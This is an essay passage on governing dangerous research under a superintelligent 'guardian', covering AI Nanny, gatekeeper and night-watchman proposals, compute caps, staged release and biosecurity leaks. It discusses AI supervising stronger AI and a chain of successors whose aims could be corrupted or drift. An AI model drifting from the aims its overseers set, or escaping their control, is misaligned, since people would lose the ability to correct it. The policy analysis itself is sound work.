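The printing press shows how technology can affect which ideas spread. The Bohemian priest Jan Hus attacked the corruption of the Church. A Church council had him burned in 1415, and his movement stayed mostly in Bohemia. A century later, after printing had spread across Europe, Martin Luther made similar attacks, and his pamphlets reached far more people than the authorities could silence. Finnveden and colleagues cite research finding that printing played a significant part in the spread of Protestantism. Whether the Reformation was moral progress is debatable, since it also led to more than a century of religious wars, but it broke a single institution's hold over belief in much of Europe.

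In the British campaign against slavery, by contrast, people changed their minds because others argued with them, even though no machine had replaced the enslaved workers on the sugar plantations. A small group, mostly Quakers, founded a committee in London in 1787 to end the slave trade, and within five years hundreds of thousands of people had signed petitions. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire.

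A reader of Dai's post is less impressed by such changes and thinks morality improved mainly because machines made it easier to be good. A rich person today can pay for services that would once have required slaves. But new machines can also make it more profitable to be bad. The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, made cleaning raw cotton much faster and helped slavery expand across the American South. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860.

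The British antislavery campaigners relied on old technology. They printed pamphlets and a famous diagram of captives packed into a slave ship, using presses much like those of three centuries earlier. A freeze on superintelligence would still leave people with books, the internet and whatever AI the guardian allowed. They would lose the moral changes that later inventions might have caused, and nobody can say whether those changes would have been improvements. The freedom to organise and publish seems safer to insist on, because the Reformation and the antislavery campaign both depended on it.

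### Three questions to ask of a guardian

No designer can promise that a guardian's first goals will be right, so the practical issue is whether people could correct them later. Three questions test this:

1. Can people amend the guardian's goals?
2. Can power change hands under it?
3. Can dissenters reopen the definition of danger?

| Guardian | Can people amend its goals? | Can power change hands? | Can dissenters reopen the definition of danger? |
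|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | No, though it should listen to claims that it has misread them | Among human governments, perhaps; the Nanny keeps overall control until its term ends | Only by persuading the Nanny that it has misread its goals |
| Gatekeeper | No procedure exists | Yes, but it would not stop a dictator from holding on to power | No, though it forbids only rival superintelligences |
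| Night watchman | Yes, if the major powers agree | Yes, except by invasion or AI-enforced dictatorship | Only through governments, or whoever settles unclear rules |

The Nanny makes poor provision for amendment, and its fixed term only partly makes up for that. Goertzel's list of goals leaves open what the Nanny's more intelligent successor should value. If the Nanny chose or shaped that successor according to its own understanding of what people want, it could pass on a moral mistake. Goertzel would answer that the 200 years give people time to work out what the successor should be like. But people would also need the authority to decide this, and none of the seven goals gives it to them.

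The gatekeeper leaves people freer in everyday politics because its permanent control extends only to superintelligence. For the same reason, it would not stop a human dictatorship from arising and using ordinary AI to watch everyone, as in Tegmark's "1984". It would also block any superintelligence that the dictator's opponents might have used to free themselves. The dictatorship could be permanent too, and it could control far more of people's lives than the gatekeeper does.

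The night watchman, at least as described, does best on all three questions. It would even let countries form a world government if they did so without coercion. But any major power could refuse an amendment, so a mistake that suited one of them might be permanent. Ordinary people who disagreed with the definition of danger would first have to persuade their own government, which would be hardest where the government tolerated the least dissent.

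The founders could give dissenters a more direct route by letting any large enough petition, from any country, force a public review of a banned technology. The governments would keep the power to change the rule, so a reckless group could not legalise engineered plagues by collecting signatures. But officials would have to hear the case for change and publish their reasons if they rejected it, so that the next generation could challenge those reasons.

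## Could dangerous research continue under supervision?

Dissenters could challenge a ban much more effectively if someone were studying the technology it forbids. A total freeze rules out such study, but several writers have proposed narrower restrictions. Governments or a guardian could ban only the worst technologies, allow AI tools that lack the most dangerous combination of abilities, audit the training of stronger AI, or confine risky work to supervised laboratories and release the results in stages.

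### Selective bans and better timing

Kurzweil thinks society can work out which dangerous lines of research to give up, a policy he calls "fine-grained relinquishment". Goertzel doubts this would work without an AI Nanny, partly because government regulators are too slow and unsophisticated to keep up with technology.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviews past attempts to restrict technology. He finds that no ban he examined was fully effective, but that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. Countries have largely respected a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people, which they agreed before any army had used one in battle. Bans tend to fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, and have strong reasons to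 do so. In the 1990s, the US government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, but computer code was too easy to copy.

By these tests, a selective ban without a guardian is more likely to work against advanced AI than against engineered viruses, because training advanced AI still takes huge data centres. But the companies and governments that want advanced AI are far more powerful than anyone who wanted blinding lasers.

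Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come first. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, suggest that governments and private funders use it when they decide what research to pay for. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, describes three kinds of protective technology:

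- **Safety technologies** modify the dangerous technology itself, like the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.
- **Defensive technologies** leave it unchanged but reduce the harm it does, as seat belts do in cars.
- **Substitutes** provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

Quantum computers could one day break nearly all current encryption, and researchers are already trying to get new encryption into use before the computers are powerful enough. A guardian could apply the same principle by holding back each dangerous technology only until a defence was ready. Each ban would then have its own condition for ending, much more specific than the readiness of humanity as a whole.

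Protective research also needs much less agreement than a ban does. If ten funders each have a 20 per cent chance of backing a useful vaccine project, the chance that at least one does is 89 per cent. The same arithmetic works against voluntary restraint. If 20 laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous experiment to be safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 64 per cent.

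The approach fails if nobody can tell which technologies are dangerous, or if a dangerous technology is easier to develop than the defence against it. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the retitled, peer-reviewed version, claims only that predicting effects and changing the timing are "sometimes viable".

### Powerful tools without AGI

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that the worst dangers come from AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He wants to forbid that combination and keep most of AI. He calls the safer alternatives "Tool AI". For instance, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a system that only answers questions could be general and very intelligent but passive.

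His plan has four parts:

1. Developers report how much computation they use to train and run large models.
2. Governments cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10^27 operations, and the speed at which a model runs at 10^20 operations a second. They can adjust both caps later.
3. Developers of systems that combine all three properties are liable for any harm, even if nobody can prove negligence. They can escape this strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.
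4. Regulators license AI in tiers. The lowest requires only notification, and the highest requires numerical safety guarantees before development starts.

The caps are meant to prevent superintelligence, while liability and licensing discourage the riskiest systems below the caps. Aguirre would enforce the caps through the few companies that make advanced chips. A chip could stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence, and several governments could share the power to approve renewals. This would need far less surveillance than a guardian that watches everyone.

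Medicine could do fairly well under these rules. AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, used about one hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, so similar tools would fall far below the caps. But Aguirre would put an expert virology system in a stricter tier, even if it were narrow and passive. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of incredible growth. In the growth models described earlier, AI held at a fixed level would stop raising the growth rate after those decades.

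Aguirre accepts that curing all diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", but he argues that people can wait until AGI is safe and that almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits. That is much too optimistic if the wait is long, because about 1.2 billion people would die in 20 years at today's death rate. His argument is more convincing for humanity's long-run future than for people who are already old.

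The caps would also weaken with time. Aguirre cites research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate applied to the most capable AI, a developer in ten years could do with 10^27 operations what would take almost 10^31 today. To keep capabilities where they were, governments would have to cut the cap within about seven and a half years to 10^24, the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Aguirre recognises the problem and says his plan would gain valuable time.

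The boundary around Tool AI may already be hard to maintain. Aguirre concedes that improving one of the three properties tends to improve the others. In March 2025, he thought tools were probably manageable if they stayed about as powerful as the best systems of the time, but they have since become more powerful. OpenAI now describes its general-purpose model Astra as able to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". Applying Aguirre's rules today could therefore restrict products that people already use.

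### A ceiling that rises

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes letting countries build more powerful AI than Aguirre's caps allow. When a country planned a training run that might produce a rival superintelligence, the watchman could block it or audit the resulting system, perhaps overseeing the whole training process. The limit on how powerful these systems could be would rise as the watchman improved itself or built stronger versions that shared its aims. It might fund these improvements by earning money in the world economy.

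Allowing research to continue under supervision avoids the permanent limit that Tegmark's gatekeeper would impose, but the supervising AI has to take each dangerous step before anyone else can. If each upgrade had a 1 per cent chance of corrupting its aims, 20 upgrades would have an 18 per cent chance of doing so at least once.

Aguirre doubts that a chain of AI systems, each aligning a stronger successor, would preserve anyone's original wishes. He imagines a fern that charms a young child into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a slightly older child, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each handover might seem to work, but the company would not end up serving the fern. The night-watchman author assumes that alignment is solved, but this would answer the objection only if the solution still worked for minds far stronger than any people had tested.

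The author suggests a conventional treaty if people do not fully trust AI. The major powers would gradually build stronger systems, and each could verify how the others trained theirs. No AI would have to judge its own successor, but there would be no guardian to stop a country that broke the agreement.

### From proposal to general release

The fourth approach is to let dangerous research continue inside supervised laboratories. Turchin and colleagues discuss a United Nations agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Members would follow safety rules and admit inspectors in exchange for access to other members' recent results. A guardian could monitor or run such laboratories and stop anyone from doing the same work elsewhere.

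Gene therapy shows how this might work outside AI. Doctors treat some genetic diseases by putting a working gene into a patient's cells, often using a modified virus as the carrier, but many people already have antibodies that block the carrier. Sandbrink, Alley and colleagues explain in *Insidious Insights* (2022) that better carriers could make treatment safer and more effective, but that general methods for designing them could also help someone create a pandemic virus.

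Suppose a team wants to develop such a method, in the form of software that could redesign many kinds of virus. The project could go through five steps.

*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* argues that people should consider misuse when they conceive and fund research on infectious disease. A review board could therefore start by asking whether a safer substitute would work. For example, tiny particles of fat can carry genes without a virus, but researchers still have trouble directing them to particular cells. If the board decides viral carriers are worth pursuing, it could limit the project to adeno-associated virus (AAV), which cannot spread between people without a helper virus. Sandbrink and colleagues recommend this limit until there is a reliable way to keep code and data from malicious users.

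**Contained work.** The team develops the software in a laboratory that the guardian monitors. The code and data stay there.

According to Sandbrink and colleagues, the agencies that oversee dual-use research often fund it too, and they lack expertise in security. An independent agency would review this project instead, and would decide separately on the treatment, the AAV designs and the software.

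Under limited use, selected hospitals treat the first patients. Approved researchers elsewhere can ask the laboratory to run the software for them but do not receive a copy.

**General release.** Any qualified doctor can now use the treatment, and the team may publish the designs that apply only to AAV. The general software stays restricted until there are good defences against its misuse, because nobody could take it back once it was released.

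Patients can therefore get the treatment even if the method behind it stays secret. But they lose the treatments that other scientists would have invented if they had been free to use the software.

The next table shows one way to divide the power to stop the project. The appeal panel would include scientists, doctors and security specialists, and neither the guardian nor the project's funders would appoint its members.

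| Step | Who can stop it | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The review board, or the guardian if it names a danger on a published list | The team, to the panel |
| Contained work | The guardian, at once, but the halt lapses after 30 days unless the panel confirms it | The team, to the panel |
| Independent review | The separate safety agency | The team or patients' groups, to the panel |
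| Limited use | The drug regulator or the guardian | Doctors and patients, to a court |
| General release | The panel or the guardian, since both must agree | Anyone, at a public review every five years |

The guardian can act alone during the contained work because a mistaken halt is easy to reverse at that stage. The last step, release, needs two approvals because a mistake there is hard to reverse.

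Appeals matter because small chances of a wrong refusal add up. If a safe project has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of five steps, only 59 per cent of safe projects reach general release. If appeals reverse half of the mistaken refusals, 77 per cent do. Appeals also let more dangerous projects through. If each step has a 50 per cent chance of stopping a dangerous project, and appeals wrongly overturn a tenth of those refusals, the share that gets through rises from 3 to 5 per cent. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage one such project could do. The real share could be much higher, because reviewers who rely on the same information tend to make the same mistakes.

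### What AI companies restricted in 2026

AI companies already release some of their work in stages. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) recommends options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, such as giving access only to trusted researchers who accept certain terms. In spring 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for specialised security work, to people who defend critical infrastructure. Neowin (2026) reports that verified developers already had fuller access to the ordinary model's hacking capabilities than the public did.

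OpenAI divided access more sharply with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety framework. That level requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced cyber capabilities, so that companies could prevent attacks without OpenAI also helping attackers. The model itself was meant for much wider release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a release to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed and says the company significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions.

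Anthropic has released one model under two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable for general use and as Claude Mythos for a restricted group. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares Astra's phased release to Mythos's restricted one and reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Mythos the day Astra came out.

These releases show that a company can sell a model widely while trying to reserve its most dangerous abilities for a few users. This resembles the limited-use step for the gene-therapy software, where researchers use a tool without receiving a copy. The company can also cut off a customer who misuses the model, as long as nobody steals the model itself.

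The two companies' restrictions are much weaker evidence about worldwide control. Turchin and colleagues call a safety measure "local" if it affects only one AI and does nothing to prevent dangerous AI elsewhere, and both companies' restrictions are local. A competitor could build an equally capable model and give everyone full access. A few days between stages is also too short to reveal slow or well-hidden misuse. The companies also choose the trusted users themselves, though they have money at stake. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue.

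### Leaks and knowledge that nobody can recall

Research in a supervised laboratory produces secrets that people can leak. Suppose 50 people have access to the gene-therapy software and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it each year. The chance of a leak within 20 years is 63 per cent. With five people it is only 10 per cent, but five people would probably discover much less. A ban on the work would avoid this danger unless somebody did the research in secret.

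If a broad vaccine would make the software much less dangerous, though, the work may have to stay secret only until the vaccine is ready. With 50 people, the chance of a leak before then is 39 per cent if the vaccine takes ten years and 22 per cent if it takes five. Funding the vaccine early therefore makes the contained work safer too.

Some defences would still work after a leak. Someone building a virus from a stolen design might have to order the DNA from a supplier. Sandberg recommends research on better screening of these orders, because comparing them with a list of known pathogens could miss new ones. A guardian could require every supplier to screen orders. As DNA-making machines become small enough for a laboratory bench, the guardian would have to watch those too, and supervision of a few laboratories could grow into supervision of biology in general.

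Secrecy can also keep slowing research after it ends. Since 1952, a US law has let the government order that patent applications be kept secret for national security. Sandberg cites research finding that these orders reduced later inventions based on the secret ones, even after officials had lifted the orders. Scientists can't build on a method they have never heard of, and by the time it is released they may have committed themselves to a worse one. If a guardian released a method after 30 years, it would not recover the work that others might have done with it in that time.

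### Could the guardian judge what it was supervising?

Even experts looking for dangerous research can miss it. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later translated his book and used it to develop stealth bombers. A guardian could make the same mistake, especially once people's tools had narrowed its lead over them.

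A guardian could require researchers to prove that their work is safe, since checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. Aguirre wants safety guarantees to consist of a number, such as the probability of a failure, and a reason to believe it. For some software, the reason could be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the program down. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes that AI will make such proofs possible for much larger programs. The guardian could check a proof without understanding everything the program does.

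A proof would help much less with the gene-therapy software. It could show that the program did exactly what its designers specified, but the danger lies in what somebody might do with the results. The guardian would have to predict that, and without proof that nobody would misuse the results, it would have a reason to refuse almost any new biology research.

Sandberg thinks people can anticipate dangers better when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. A guardian could therefore approve only modest advances and study each one before allowing the next. This would make surprises less likely but slow the research. The guardian would still face the circular problem of judging a system's safety before anyone has studied one like it.

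A stronger supervisor might help with AI research. Axios reports that Astra is the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. This early example of AI overseeing the development of more capable AI doesn't show that a weaker supervisor would notice a danger that only a stronger mind could understand.

### A monopoly on discovery

If only the guardian's laboratories could do dangerous research, whoever controlled them would see every discovery first. They could favour their own companies or armies and describe the delay for everyone else as a safety measure. Research would also suffer, because scientists rejected by the laboratories could not try elsewhere. In the earlier example, a vaccine project had an 89 per cent chance of support from at least one of ten funders, but it would have only a 20 per cent chance if it had to rely on one of them.

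Several rival laboratories would reduce both problems. Under the night-watchman proposal, if the United States and China could not trust one watchman, each could build its own, with the Chinese one overseeing America and its allies and the American one overseeing everyone else. A similar arrangement could work for laboratories, with each side inspecting the other's laboratories and reviewing their refusals. Aguirre recommends publicly owned and non-profit AI development as a counterweight to a few large companies. Governments could also require the laboratories to license every approved treatment to any qualified manufacturer, so that the laboratories would not control the supply of medicine as well as the research.

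More laboratories would mean more people who could leak. Ten laboratories with 50 staff each would have a 39 per cent chance of a leak each year, compared with 5 per cent for one. A sensible compromise would be to allow very few laboratories to handle the most dangerous methods and as many as possible to work on defences. The line between the two kinds of work would need regular review, because some vaccine research uses the same modified viruses as gene therapy and could produce the same dangerous knowledge.
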